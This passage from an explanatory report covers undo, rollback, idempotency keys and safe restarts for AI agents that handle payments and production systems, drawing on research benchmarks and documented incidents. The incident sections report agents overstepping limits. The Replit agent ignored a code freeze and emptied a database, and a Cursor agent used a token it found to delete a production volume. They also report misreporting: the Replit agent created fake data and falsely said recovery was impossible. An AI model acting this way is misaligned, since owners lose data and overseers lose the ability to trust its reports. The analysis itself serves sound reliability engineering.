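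The best evidence for undo comes from comparing an agent's results with and without it. On the AIOpsLab benchmark, the agent STRATUS solved two problems when limited to one attempt at each, three when it could retry without undoing its failed attempts, and nine when it undid each failed attempt before retrying. On ITBench, it solved nine of 18 problems with or without undo. In eight of the 18, restarting the failed programs was enough to clear the alerts, so the agent had little damage of its own to reverse. Undo seems to help most when a failed attempt leaves the system harder to repair.

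In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), several of whom had also worked on STRATUS, retested it on 90 problems with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. STRATUS repaired 78.5% of the failures, but only 61.1% when the researchers added noise (brief disturbances unrelated to the failure). Claude Code, using the same model, repaired 75.6% without noise and 76.3% with it.

Clark and colleagues attribute STRATUS's lead in the noise-free test to its ability to undo and retry. The lead is weak evidence for this, since it is only about three points and the two agents differ in many other ways. They also observed that agents tended to pursue the first anomaly they found, even if it was noise. Noise might also affect the undo, because an unrelated alert during the check could make STRATUS reverse a good repair. This is speculation, but a company could easily test it before relying on alerts to trigger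 an undo.

### Exact undo and a single writer

The proof assumes that only one agent can change the system at a time. STRATUS uses a lock to enforce this among its own agents, but the lock doesn't stop people or other software from making changes. In the supplier example, staff also changed the system when they corrected 30 records. An undo that wrote back the values from 10:00 would erase their corrections, just as restoring the snapshot did.

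*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* notes that when several agents' actions interleave, compensating for one agent's work may require coordination with the others. Suppose one agent mistakenly raises a customer's credit limit, and another accepts an order because of the higher limit. Restoring the old limit would not cancel the order.

If a company locked the supplier database while its agent worked, clerks would have to wait for the agent to finish. Garcia-Molina and Salem designed sagas to avoid this kind of delay.

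The proof also assumes that the system doesn't change while agents are only reading from it. In practice, a disk may fail during that time and raise severity above its starting value, even if the agent changed nothing.

The other demanding assumption is that actions can be undone exactly. Chen and colleagues concede that this remains difficult for state inside applications and for interactions with outside systems, and that some operations need more elaborate compensation. Restoring a component's old settings doesn't fulfill the customer requests that failed in the meantime. The invoice agent could realistically undo its changes to ledger entries and supplier records exactly if nobody has used them yet, but it couldn't do the same for a bank transfer. It could still use STRATUS's method for the ledger and supplier records if the company held each bank instruction in a queue until the transaction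 committed.

### Outcome checks as triggers for undo

STRATUS uses its severity measure as an outcome check and automatically starts an undo if severity rises. It keeps any change that leaves measured severity the same, even a harmful one, so an agent could do unmeasured damage in one transaction after another without contradicting the proof.

Suppose a company defines severity for its invoice agent as the number of unmatched invoices plus three times the number of rejected payments. With 40 unmatched invoices and two rejected payments, severity is 46. The agent then copies the account number from each invoice into the supplier record. Every invoice now matches and the bank accepts every payment, so severity falls to 0 and the transaction commits. If one of the invoices is forged, the agent has put its account number in the supplier record, and that change helped lower severity.

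Clark and colleagues point out a similar problem on ITBench, where restarting programs could clear the alerts in eight of the 18 problems without fixing the underlying defect. Chen and colleagues rightly argue that without undo, hidden side effects such as faulty settings could build up unnoticed. But their own rule would miss the same side effects if they caused no alert, violation or loss of capacity.

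Combining several checks narrows this gap. Before STRATUS treats a repair as finished, it confirms that the alert has cleared, user requests succeed and all components are healthy. In one test, every component looked healthy, but 115 of 117 simulated requests failed. The agent kept looking, found that a service was running the wrong program file and fixed it. None of the next 120 requests failed. For the invoice agent, the protected copy of the supplier record suggested earlier could provide a similar additional check.

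The company will still discover some mistakes only after the commit. If suppliers typically complain after three weeks, it should keep the log of old values for longer than that. But when an undo happens late, people will have to review more records, because staff will have changed more of them by then.

An automatic trigger also reverses some correct work. Suppose the agent gets 200 of 10,000 invoices wrong, and an outcome check catches 90% of the errors but wrongly flags 1% of the correct invoices. The check then flags 180 wrong invoices and 98 correct ones, so about 35% of the resulting undos are mistakes. That may be tolerable if undoing means reopening a ledger entry that a clerk can close again. It's much worse if the company asks suppliers to return 98 correct payments. Automatic triggers therefore suit undos that are easy and exact, but a person should confirm a compensating action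 that affects somebody outside the company.

### Keeping what the agent learned

An agent that forgets a failed attempt may repeat it after the undo. *AgentRewind* reduces this risk by having the agent write itself a note recording its failed attempts before going back. The agent also chooses when to go back and to which checkpoint.

In one case, an agent had to repair a software library for astronomy images and catalogue a set of files, including six deliberately damaged ones that it had to leave unchanged. It ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the six files. An agent without rewind later recreated damaged files, but they didn't match the originals. An agent that started from scratch after each failure got the originals back but lost its repairs to the library, and none of its 26 further attempts succeeded. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the point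 just before the catalogue step. This kept the repairs and restored the original files, and the agent had the note with a warning about the setting.

The researchers tested several variants with GPT-5.4 on MettleBench, their own set of 82 engineering tasks.

| What happens after a failed submission | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Agent continues without undoing anything | 62.2% |
| Agent starts again with notes on earlier attempts | 78.0% |
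| Full AgentRewind: files and conversation go back, note stays | 87.8% |
| Files go back, conversation does not | 65.9% |
| Conversation goes back, files do not | 43.9% |
| Files and conversation go back, without a note | 51.2% |

Rolling back the conversation without the files was worse than undoing nothing, probably because the agent then had outdated information about its own files. Restoring a run creates the same problem for an invoice agent, because its earlier payments remain in place and it may make them again.

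AgentRewind also helped agents that were already stuck. It recovered 15 of 50 failed runs, while agents that continued without it recovered four. With the weaker GPT-5.4 mini, it solved 51.2% of the tasks, compared with 33.7% for continuing and 43.1% for starting again. The difference from starting again was not statistically significant.

The gain was much smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing benchmark, where success rose from 78.7% to 83.1%. After each submission in the MettleBench tests, a checking program reported to the agent the first requirement it had failed. An invoice agent seldom gets such reliable feedback, so its ability to rewind at the right time would depend on the company's outcome checks. AgentRewind also restores only files in the working folder, so it can't undo the effects of network requests or calls to outside services.

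Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, take the decision to go back away from the acting agent. Their method is called rollback-induced reflection. The agent can request a rollback, but a reviewer decides, using the same language model with different instructions. The reviewer also inspects the work at intervals, which get shorter when the work seems to be going badly. If it approves a rollback, the system looks for the latest checkpoint from which the agent can avoid the failure:

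$$r^* = \max\{\, i : \text{restoring checkpoint } i \text{ removes the cause of the failure} \,\}$$

Rolling back to the latest checkpoint before the error preserves as much good work as possible. Suppose an invoice agent misread the payment terms in a contract file at step 12 and started changing supplier records at step 20. Returning to step 19 would restore the records, but the agent has to go back to before step 12 because it would otherwise still have the wrong terms in its context and enter them again.

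The method keeps the goal, general knowledge about the environment, a history of earlier attempts and an explanation of the latest failure. It leaves out claims about the current state, since the rollback may have made them false. In the supplier example, it should keep "the payment terms are in column F" and drop "400 suppliers have 60-day terms".

Yu and colleagues tested the method on simulated household tasks, simulated science experiments and questions that require research with tools. Average success was 47.0% with Qwen3-14B (3.1 percentage points above the best competing method), 69.4% with DeepSeek-V3 (6.6 points above) and 76.5% with Qwen3.8-27B (3.0 points above). In one of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, a method that keeps notes but restores nothing did slightly better.

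The method averaged fewer than 1.3 rollbacks per science task. On these tasks, DeepSeek-V3 succeeded 69.4% of the time with rollback alone, 70.5% with notes alone and 76.8% with both. The AgentRewind results are consistent with these. However, both studies measured task completion, not whether the agent repaired harm to anyone else.

Keeping lessons carries the same risk as keeping memory after a version rollback, since a note based on a forged invoice can remain after the undo. Yu and colleagues advise treating observations as unverified if they depend on reversed actions. That wouldn't help here, because the forged invoice is still in the inbox.

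### What rewind products restore

In August 2025, the recovery vendor Rubrik announced Agent Rewind, a product separate from the research system with nearly the same name. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Rubrik Hits 'Undo' on AI Agent Mistakes* (2025) describes the product as a way to track, audit and roll back agents' actions.

According to TechRepublic's *Fix AI Agent Mistakes With Rubrik’s Agent Rewind*, Agent Rewind restores files, databases and configurations, and records every agent action along with the prompt or plan behind it. Channel Insider's *Rubrik Debuts Agent Rewind, Addresses Agentic AI Errors* reports that it relies on an audit trail and on snapshots that nobody can alter. This combination would suit the supplier example, where the audit trail could identify the 400 records and the snapshot could supply their old values.

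Rubrik's launch announcement, *When AI Agents Go Awry* (2025), lists routing transactions among the jobs agents already do. In a product brief, Rubrik promises "the ability to safely undo unwanted actions", but its general manager for AI conceded to IT Brew that this promise needs qualifying for payments. Restoring the database row that records a payment may even hide that the money was sent.

Rubrik's descriptions explain the product's purpose but include no measurements of how well it works. A buyer could test it on a copy of its own supplier database. In the test, an agent changes 400 records, and a clerk corrects 30 of them and registers a new supplier before somebody clicks "rewind". The product should restore the other 370 records, keep and report the 30 corrections, and leave the new supplier in place. Before the rewind, the agent should also send a payment to a test account, so the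 buyer can see whether the product lists the payment as something it can't undo or simply reports success.

The buyer should then repeat the test with several faults at once, such as the database connection failing halfway through the rewind. *UndoBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents recover from faults in simulated software, cautions that high scores with one fault at a time don't guarantee resilience when failures cascade.

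## Why can an agent repeat an action after it is restarted?

An agent can pay an invoice twice if its records still list the invoice as unpaid after the first payment. The bank's confirmation may never have arrived, or a run restore may have returned the agent to a point before it paid.

### Lost acknowledgements

Suppose the invoice agent orders a payment of €2,000. The bank makes the payment, but the connection fails before the confirmation arrives, so the agent receives only a timeout message. Engineers call this a lost acknowledgement. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) points out that methods that teach agents to revise a failed plan don't help here, because the action may have succeeded.

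The agent would get the same message whether the order never reached the bank, the bank was still processing it, or the bank had paid but the confirmation was lost. Sending the order again is right only if the first one never arrived. If the agent handles 10,000 payments a day and one confirmation in 1,000 is lost after the bank has paid, always trying again creates ten duplicate payments a day, which comes to €20,000 at €2,000 per invoice.

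An agent can avoid a duplicate payment by checking the account before paying again. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine models on simulated services for billing, email and other business tasks, while a hidden ledger recorded every action that took effect. After a lost acknowledgement, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of cases, because they nearly always checked first. Two weaker models duplicated it in 18% of cases.

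Checking worked much less well when the first request was still on its way. The same six models duplicated the action in 56% of cases. They checked, found no sign of the action, and sent the request again before the original went through. When the network delivered a single request twice, the duplication rate was 74%. The agent got no error message, so it had no reason to check.

Li proves that checking alone can't solve this problem. Suppose an order times out, and compare two situations. In the first, the order has disappeared for good. In the second, the bank will carry it out after a delay $\delta$. Until the payment appears in the account, every check gives the same result in both. An agent that always gets the supplier paid in the first situation must send a second order at some point, say within time $T$. If payments take a further time $\lambda$ to show up in the account and

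$$\delta > T + \lambda$$

then the agent also sends a second order in the second situation, and the company pays twice.

Waiting before the check is safe only if the bank guarantees a maximum processing time. When Li's delayed requests always took effect after 90 seconds, waiting two minutes raised the share of actions carried out exactly once to 99%. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, waiting an hour raised it to only 84%. An invoice agent can wait longer than most agents, but even a day might not be long enough unless the bank has stated a limit.

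Having no way to check earlier actions was safer than having an unreliable one. When the agents could look up earlier actions, the strongest models duplicated about 30% of those that had no protection against repeats. When they couldn't, they duplicated 13%, because they usually asked a person instead. Software that checks on the agent's behalf can also increase duplicates. When such software told GPT-6 Sol that it would check before any retry, the model asked a person less often, and the share of delayed requests it duplicated rose from 50% to 71%.

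The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate, so the company needs an outcome check to find most duplicates.

### Idempotency keys

An idempotency key is a label on a request that lets the receiving system recognise a repeat and avoid carrying it out twice. If the agent sends a payment order with the key "A17" and later sends it again with the same key, the bank returns the result of the first order. This also works if the first order is still on its way, because the bank acts on only one order with that key.

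In Li's main tests, only two of the eleven kinds of action that needed a key accepted one. When Li made all of them accept keys, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4% with no other change, because the agents attached keys in 98% of runs without being told to. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key after a delay produced a duplicate. Nearly all the remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key. In two cases the agent made up a new key for the retry, and the action happened twice both times.

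A key must also be mandatory to protect every payment. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) describes a checkout service that requires a key on its ordinary web interface but not on its Model Context Protocol interface for agents. An agent can therefore send a valid order with no protection against repeats.

Keys also expire. *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026) cites a draft internet standard under which the receiving system keeps a key for a limited time that it chooses. The company has to make sure that its longest possible delay between two attempts is shorter than that. If the bank keeps keys for 24 hours, and the agent crashes at 6 p.m. on Friday and restarts 62 hours later, at 8 a.m. on Monday, the bank will no longer recognise the key and will pay again.

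Some models also choose the wrong key when given more than one. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) told models that a request had timed out and that repeating it with the original key was safe, then added a line containing a second, invalid key. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the original key in 10 of 40 decisions when the invalid key was labelled a "candidate recovery key", and in 39 of 40 when it was labelled an "alternative key string". Two related models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, chose correctly every time. The test covered only four software tasks, but it is a good reason to have ordinary software, rather than the model, attach the key.

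### Restoring a run to a point before the payment

Suppose the agent saves a checkpoint at 10:00, pays an invoice at 10:05 and crashes at 10:10. A run restore returns it to its 10:00 state, before the payment. The restored agent has no sign that it paid, whereas after a lost acknowledgement the agent has an error message that might prompt it to check.

An idempotency key prevents a second payment only if the restored agent sends the same key again. A language model writes each request anew, so it may generate a different key. *ACRFence* demonstrated this using Claude Code with an open model, Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank that detected repeats by their reference number. In all 10 trials with a restore, the agent made the transfer again under a new reference number and the bank accepted it. The 10 trials without a restore produced no duplicates. Ten trials with one model don't establish how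 often this happens elsewhere, but they show that the restore caused the duplicates. An ordinary program that picked a random reference number after the checkpoint would have the same problem.

Wang and colleagues note that the content of the request may also change. The restored agent might word the payment description differently, or read the invoice again and get a different amount.

The software that runs the agent can repeat actions even if no model is involved. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) tested how five agent frameworks continue an interrupted run, using fixed programs in place of a language model. According to CrewAI's documentation, restoring a run doesn't repeat completed work, but in the test it did. LangGraph didn't repeat completed work after a pause for approval, but did after a crash. LlamaIndex Workflows warns developers that it may run earlier steps again. A company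 that moves its agent to another framework may therefore start making duplicate payments even if the agent's instructions stay the same.

Khan also found that several processes could use the same approval. When they resumed one paused run at the same time, nearly all of them carried out the approved action. If a manager approves an €18,000 payment and two servers resume the run at once, the company may pay €36,000.

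*ACRFence* lists related problems reported in 12 agent frameworks. In CrewAI, for example, agents sent emails again, and in the automation tool n8n, retries led to repeated charges. Some reports concern other faults, such as an undo in the coding tool Cursor that also reverted unrelated agents' work. The list shows that such problems are widespread, but not how often they occur. *ACRFence* also warns that someone could deliberately misuse a restore, so a company should limit who may trigger one.

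Its proposed remedy is to log every irreversible action outside the agent. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new request with the log. If the request meant the same thing as an earlier one, the agent would get the recorded result instead of repeating the action. If it differed in substance, for instance in the recipient, the system would block it until someone explicitly started a new branch of work. The researchers had not built this remedy, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a request.

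*AgentRewind* already uses a simpler method. When it returns an agent to a checkpoint, it reads the results of all earlier tool calls from a log instead of making the calls again. This prevents the agent from repeating a payment made before the checkpoint. The agent can still repeat the 10:05 payment, because it redoes everything after the 10:00 checkpoint.

### A key built from the invoice

The company can avoid depending on the model's choice of reference by computing the key from the invoice itself:

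$$\text{key} = \text{hash}(\text{invoice number},\ \text{payee},\ \text{amount})$$

A hash turns any text into a short code, and the same text always gives the same code. If the agent pays invoice INV-2093 from supplier 4471 for €2,000, crashes and starts again, the software hashes the payment details into the same key and the bank recognises the repeat. *UndoBench* uses similar keys, built from the task and the values in the tool call. This assumes that two identical calls within a task are meant to be the same action.

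That assumption doesn't always hold for invoices, and small differences in the values can also defeat the key.

| Situation | Effect on the key | Result |
|---|---|---|
| After a restart, the agent reads the number as "INV 2093" | Changes | The supplier gets paid twice |
| After a restart, the agent deducts a 2% discount and orders €1,960 | Changes | The supplier gets paid twice |
| The supplier sends the same bill again under a new number | Changes | The supplier gets paid twice |
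| The company owes two equal instalments on one invoice | Stays the same | The second instalment remains unpaid |
| The first payment bounced and the agent orders it again | Stays the same | The bank may return the old result without paying |

The software should take the invoice number and the supplier's number from the ledger entry, not from the agent's latest reading of the PDF. Adding an instalment number solves the fourth problem, and adding an attempt number solves the fifth, as long as the attempt number goes up only after the bank confirms that the money came back.

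The discount is harder to deal with. Li's simulated billing service follows the rules of the payments company Stripe and rejects a repeated key that comes with different values. If the bank does the same, the company can leave the amount out of the key. The order for €1,960 then has the same key as the order for €2,000, so the bank rejects it. A clerk has to look into the rejection, but the supplier doesn't get paid twice. No key can catch a bill that arrives again under a second number, because the software treats it as a new invoice. The company needs a separate check for duplicate bills.

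### How often agents recover

The main study in *UndoBench*, published in October 2026, tested how agents cope with lost acknowledgements in 12 business tasks, including a wire transfer, a subscription renewal and a database change. The researchers ran each trial twice from the same starting conditions, once normally and once with a fault that let the action take effect but suppressed the acknowledgement. Comparing the two runs shows whether an agent failed because it couldn't do the task or because it couldn't recover from the fault.

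Across 2,880 such pairs, covering three ways of handling errors, the agents succeeded 83.5% of the time without a fault. In the pairs where they succeeded without a fault, they recovered from the fault only 46.7% of the time. With plain retry, which resends a failed call up to three times, 53.3% of trials produced a duplicate.

That is far more than the 0.5% Li found for strong models after the same kind of fault, probably in part because plain retry repeats the call without checking anything. When Li added software that automatically repeated failed requests, the share of tasks with every action carried out exactly once fell from 72% to 50%, because the duplicate existed before the model learned of the error. A company should therefore turn off automatic retries for payments that have no key.

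In *UndoBench*, idempotency keys reduced the duplicate rate only from 53.3% to 45.4%. The agent's software attached a key to every action, but only three of the 12 receiving systems checked it. On those three, keys eliminated duplicates, and recovery on the wire transfer rose from 65% to 100%. Three other systems blocked or absorbed repeats by other means. For example, a database rejected a second attempt to create the same table. On five of the remaining six systems, every trial with a key still produced a duplicate, and on the sixth 45% did.

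The main study used two small open models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion. The researchers later repeated it with two commercial models.

| Model | Success without a fault | Recovery with plain retry | Recovery with keys | Duplicates with plain retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama models | 83.5% | 42.8% | 53.5% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80.7% | 21.1% | 33.3% | 65.6% |
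| GLM-5.2 | 77.7% | 21.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |

The commercial models did no better, but 12 tasks are too few for a precise comparison. With plain retry, the 95% range for Gemini's recovery rate is 3% to 44%. The gain from keys was not statistically significant for either group of models.

In a further test, the researchers made all 12 systems recognise the keys. Recovery by the two commercial models rose from 33.2% to 97.2%, and none of the 960 trials produced a duplicate. So the earlier result was weak because systems ignored the keys. The test doesn't cover expiry, because the simulated systems kept every key for the whole trial.

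Checking before a retry also did well. On the payment tasks, the checking software couldn't confirm whether the payment had gone through, so it didn't retry. *UndoBench* counted this as a full recovery, but it was the right outcome only because the payment had succeeded in every one of these trials. If the order had never reached the bank, not retrying would have left the supplier unpaid.

Keys don't repair work that stops halfway. In four tasks, the researchers interrupted a multi-part change. Plain retries and ordinary keys never led to recovery. Checking before retrying worked every time on one task and never on the other three. An invoice agent could crash after entering an invoice in the ledger but before closing the purchase order. Repeating the ledger entry with the same key would be harmless, but someone would still have to close the order.

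### A safe restart

Before resuming the agent, the company has to find out what the agent did after the checkpoint. This requires a log outside the agent, in which the software records each payment order and its key before sending the order. If the software recorded orders only after the bank replied, the log would lack any payment whose confirmation got lost.

Suppose the last checkpoint dates from 10:00, the agent crashes at 10:30, and the log contains 500 payment orders from that half hour. The restart then has three steps:

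1. **Query the outside system.** While the agent is still stopped, the software asks the bank for the status of all 500 orders.
2. **Reconcile.** The software compares the answers with the ledger, the purchase orders and the agent's saved state, and corrects whatever disagrees.
3. **Resume.** A single process continues the run, with the corrected state and the original keys.

According to Liu and colleagues, resending an order whose status remains unclear is justified only if the original key still protects it, or if there is proof that the first attempt has ended without effect and can't take effect later. A search that finds nothing doesn't prove this, because the order may still be on its way.

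| Bank's answer | Orders | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Paid | 490 | Marks the invoices as paid in the ledger and in the agent's saved state |
| Still processing | 6 | Waits and asks again |
| Finally rejected | 3 | Corrects the cause and lets the agent place a new order |
| Not found | 1 | Sends the order again with its original key, or has a clerk call the bank if the key has expired |

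Without the first two steps, the restored agent would treat all 500 invoices as unpaid. It could then repeat the 490 completed payments, and at €2,000 each, those duplicates alone would total €980,000.

Before the company resumes the run, it should also find out why the agent stopped. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs and judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35. In 56, the mistake was in a plan or rule that the restored agent would have followed again.

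## What happened when agents deleted production data?

Data can be restored only if a copy survives, and an agent with broad access can delete the copy along with the original. In two well-documented incidents, coding agents deleted production data, and the owners recovered it after being told or fearing that it was permanently lost. In a third, a developer permanently lost tens of thousands of working files because he had no copy elsewhere.

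### Replit and SaaStr, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who build software businesses, spent nine days building a web app on Replit. Users of Replit describe a program, and an agent writes it. Lemkin built the whole app there and used Replit's own database, according to an article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, which was based on an interview with Replit's chief executive. The agent that wrote the code could therefore also change the live records.

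Lemkin had two safeguards. Fortune (2025) reports that the project was under a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to production systems. According to SFist (2025), the agent also had instructions to show all proposed changes before making them. Neither safeguard removed the agent's access to the database, and the agent ran commands that emptied it. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles.

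Lemkin made the deletion public on 18 July, but it isn't clear how long the loss had gone unnoticed by then. SaaStr accuses the agent of trying to conceal the deletion, and The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reports that the agent also produced fake data. A quick look at an app filled with fake records won't reveal that the real ones are missing.

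The agent then told Lemkin that Replit's rollback didn't cover databases and that it had destroyed every earlier version. Both statements were wrong. Lemkin wrote the same day that "the rollback did work", in posts that LatestLY reproduces. The engineer Vanlightly writes that Lemkin ran the rollback against the agent's advice, while according to the article based on the interview, Replit recovered the data. The two accounts are compatible, since Lemkin used a function that Replit had built.

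The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start documentation already listed database changes as something a rollback reverts. Like a snapshot restore, a rollback also discards later work, including the user's own edits and the conversation with the agent. If Lemkin had believed the agent and spent a week rebuilding the database, a later rollback would have erased that work too.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and offered Lemkin a refund. Replit announced improvements to rollback and began to separate development databases from production databases automatically, so an agent that makes the same mistake during development destroys only test records. SaaStr wrote that a new release a few days later addressed many of the problems, but still questioned whether people without a developer should build paid apps that hold customers' personal data this way.

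### PocketOS, Cursor and Railway, April 2026

PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle records, already had the separation that Replit lacked. Its founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate setup for tests. The agent's credentials didn't match, and it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database.

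To do so, the agent searched for an access token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send Railway a single request that deleted the production volume. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

Crane writes that Railway's tokens can't be restricted and that each one gives full control. But Railway's reply, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, lists narrower options, including tokens limited to one project and one environment. Abdelwahab concedes that the steps for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious, so PocketOS ended up with a token that had access to its entire account. A token limited to staging would have prevented the deletion, but it would not have restricted which actions were allowed within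 staging, and PocketOS needed one that could only change domains. Railway offers finer permissions to outside apps that act for a user, but Abdelwahab describes none for ordinary tokens.

Cursor's standing instructions also barred the agent from running destructive commands on the code history unless the user asked for them, and PocketOS had added its own safety rules. Crane cites Cursor's advertised guardrails, which are supposed to stop commands that could destroy a production environment. It's unclear why the guardrails didn't stop the request, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

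When a customer deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard, Railway waited 48 hours before erasing it, and the customer could cancel during that time. The agent instead used Railway's API, where deletion requests took effect immediately.

### Why the backups disappeared and how the data came back

Crane blames the loss of the backups on Railway storing them in the same volume as the data. Railway's documentation page *Backups* supports him, warning that "Wiping a volume deletes all backups". It also explains that a backup takes up space only for data that isn't already in the volume or another backup. This saves money, but a backup that shares most of its data with the original isn't an independent copy.

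Abdelwahab instead writes that deleting the volume also triggered a deletion of its backups, which made them "look unavailable" in the dashboard. Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, whether or not the customer has set up backups. In the ABC News report *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026), Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, mentions both kinds of backup. Neither he nor Abdelwahab says which kind the data was restored from.

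Crane says he alerted Cooper and another Railway employee publicly on X within ten minutes of the deletion. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible. Meanwhile, PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, the most recent one it could find. On Saturday morning, people arrived to pick up cars, and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

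On Sunday, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Leib reports that Crane and Cooper both said the data was restored 30 minutes after they spoke. This is hard to reconcile with Crane's first statement, which quotes a reply from Cooper to the original alert. The 30 minutes cover only the last step, and PocketOS's outage and data gaps lasted about two days.

Tom's Hardware describes the restored data as apparently complete. The hours of manual work were still lost, and PocketOS presumably had to merge the restored data with anything its customers had entered in the three-month-old version over the weekend.

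Restoring the old backup also left the database inconsistent with outside records. The payments company Stripe continued to bill customers who had joined in the previous three months, but their accounts were missing from the restored database. The mismatch would be larger for an agent that processes invoices. Three months contain about 65 working days, so at 10,000 invoices a day, a ledger restored from a three-month-old backup would lack about 650,000 invoices. The bank would already have paid most of them, but an agent that read the same inbox again would treat them as new.

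Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to API requests and backup deletions, and plans to make the choice of token clearer. Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's own connection for agents, which uses short-lived credentials and a fixed set of tools. The fixed tools limit what an agent can do. He claims they make it impossible for an agent to "go rogue", but an agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong target.

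### Two customers who didn't get the same rescue

Other Railway customers were less fortunate than PocketOS. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident, a customer with two conflicting volumes deleted the wrong one with the same kind of request. A Railway employee replied in the support forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) that the deletion was immediate and permanent. The employee didn't mention the disaster backups that Railway says it keeps for everyone.

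A copy of that customer's data may have existed at the other site. If so, the difference was that Crane reached the chief executive through a post that millions of people saw. A company that relies on a provider's disaster backups should have a contract that gives it the right to use them and sets a maximum restore time. Crane also asks providers to publish recovery times.

The disaster backups couldn't restore the second customer's data. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad describes a command that destroyed all the tables inside a working database and asks for the same help PocketOS got. The answer on the forum was that Railway guards against the loss of a volume but can't reverse a command run inside an intact one. The customer had a copy of the database's files from before any restart and was trying to reconstruct the tables from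 them.

The new 48-hour delay has the same gap, because an agent with the database password can delete every row without deleting the volume. Point-in-time recovery covers this case. According to Railway's guide to database backups, the database continuously copies its log of changes to separate storage, and the customer can restore it to any moment the log covers, such as one minute before the deletion.

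### A developer's working files, September 2026

The clearest recent account of a permanent loss comes from a developer who used Claude Code to repair software for analysing historical stock-option prices. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, he told the agent to copy the relevant files, work on the copies and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went smoothly.

The last job was to rebuild a test environment, starting by clearing out the old one. The old environment contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but point to another location, in this case the developer's live files. The cleanup followed the junctions and deleted everything it found there. It removed about 55,550 files, of which 48,218 were live and only about 7,300 were supposed to be deleted.

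TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that the deletion took 103 seconds, or about 540 files a second, and that the cleanup script had an incomplete safeguard. Nobody could have read what was happening and stopped it in time, but an automatic limit on deletions, like the one in Cordon, could have stopped it. A limit of 10,000 files would have allowed the intended cleanup and blocked this deletion.

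The developer used Git, software that records every version of a file, but the cleanup also destroyed the Git history, which was on the same computer. Git could still list thousands of file names but could not recover their contents. He had no copy on a remote service such as GitHub, and he did not get the files back.

The evidence for this case is weaker than for the other two. TechRadar's reports rest on a Reddit post that has since disappeared, and the victim was one developer, not a company with customers. In a Swedish case, the loss is confirmed but its cause is disputed. The finished edit of a season of the television programme *The Challenge Sverige* vanished weeks before its planned premiere on 22 November 2026. The newspaper Aftonbladet's sources blame an AI agent with access to the production company's server. The broadcaster, TV4, blames "the human factor", according to Tom's Hardware's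 *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* notes that TV4's programme director did not completely rule out AI involvement.

Both sides accept that the backup failed. The raw footage survived, so editors can cut the season again. However, TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* reports that several hundred days of work were lost and that the premiere has moved to 2027.

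### Keeping backups out of the agent's reach

An agent can use any credential it can find, including those the company never gave it. PocketOS's agent used a token that nobody had given it. The token covered every project in the Railway account, so moving the backups to a different project wouldn't have protected them.

Backups are safer in a separate account whose credentials are not on any machine the agent can use. The backup system should collect the data itself through read-only access to the database. If the agent's machine sends the copies instead, it needs write access to the backup storage, and the agent may be able to use that access to overwrite the backups.

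Letting an agent use the software that manages a company's servers can be as dangerous as giving it a token. In an incident reported in March 2026, Alexey Grigorev had Claude Code manage two websites with Terraform, a tool that creates and removes entire server setups from a written description. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots*, the description covered both sites, so one "destroy" command removed both, along with a database holding two and a half years of records and the snapshots Grigorev had counted on as backups. Amazon's support staff restored the data in about a day. Grigorev then turned on deletion protection, stopped the agent from running Terraform commands and began reviewing each plan himself.

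A waiting period helps only if somebody notices the deletion before the period ends. If an agent deletes a volume at 5 p.m. on Friday, a 48-hour delay ends on Sunday, before anyone is back in the office. The company should choose a delay longer than its longest weekend, or have the system alert someone on duty as soon as a deletion is scheduled.

Grigorev also introduced regular tests of restoring the database. Testing is the only way to discover that a backup doesn't work before somebody needs it. *The Challenge Sverige*'s backup apparently didn't work. Tests can also resolve contradictions in documentation. Railway's guide to database backups warns that restoring a backup removes all newer ones, while its general page on backups says the newer ones remain on the old volume. If the guide is right, a customer who restores the wrong backup can't then switch to a newer one.

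### An agent's statements about recovery

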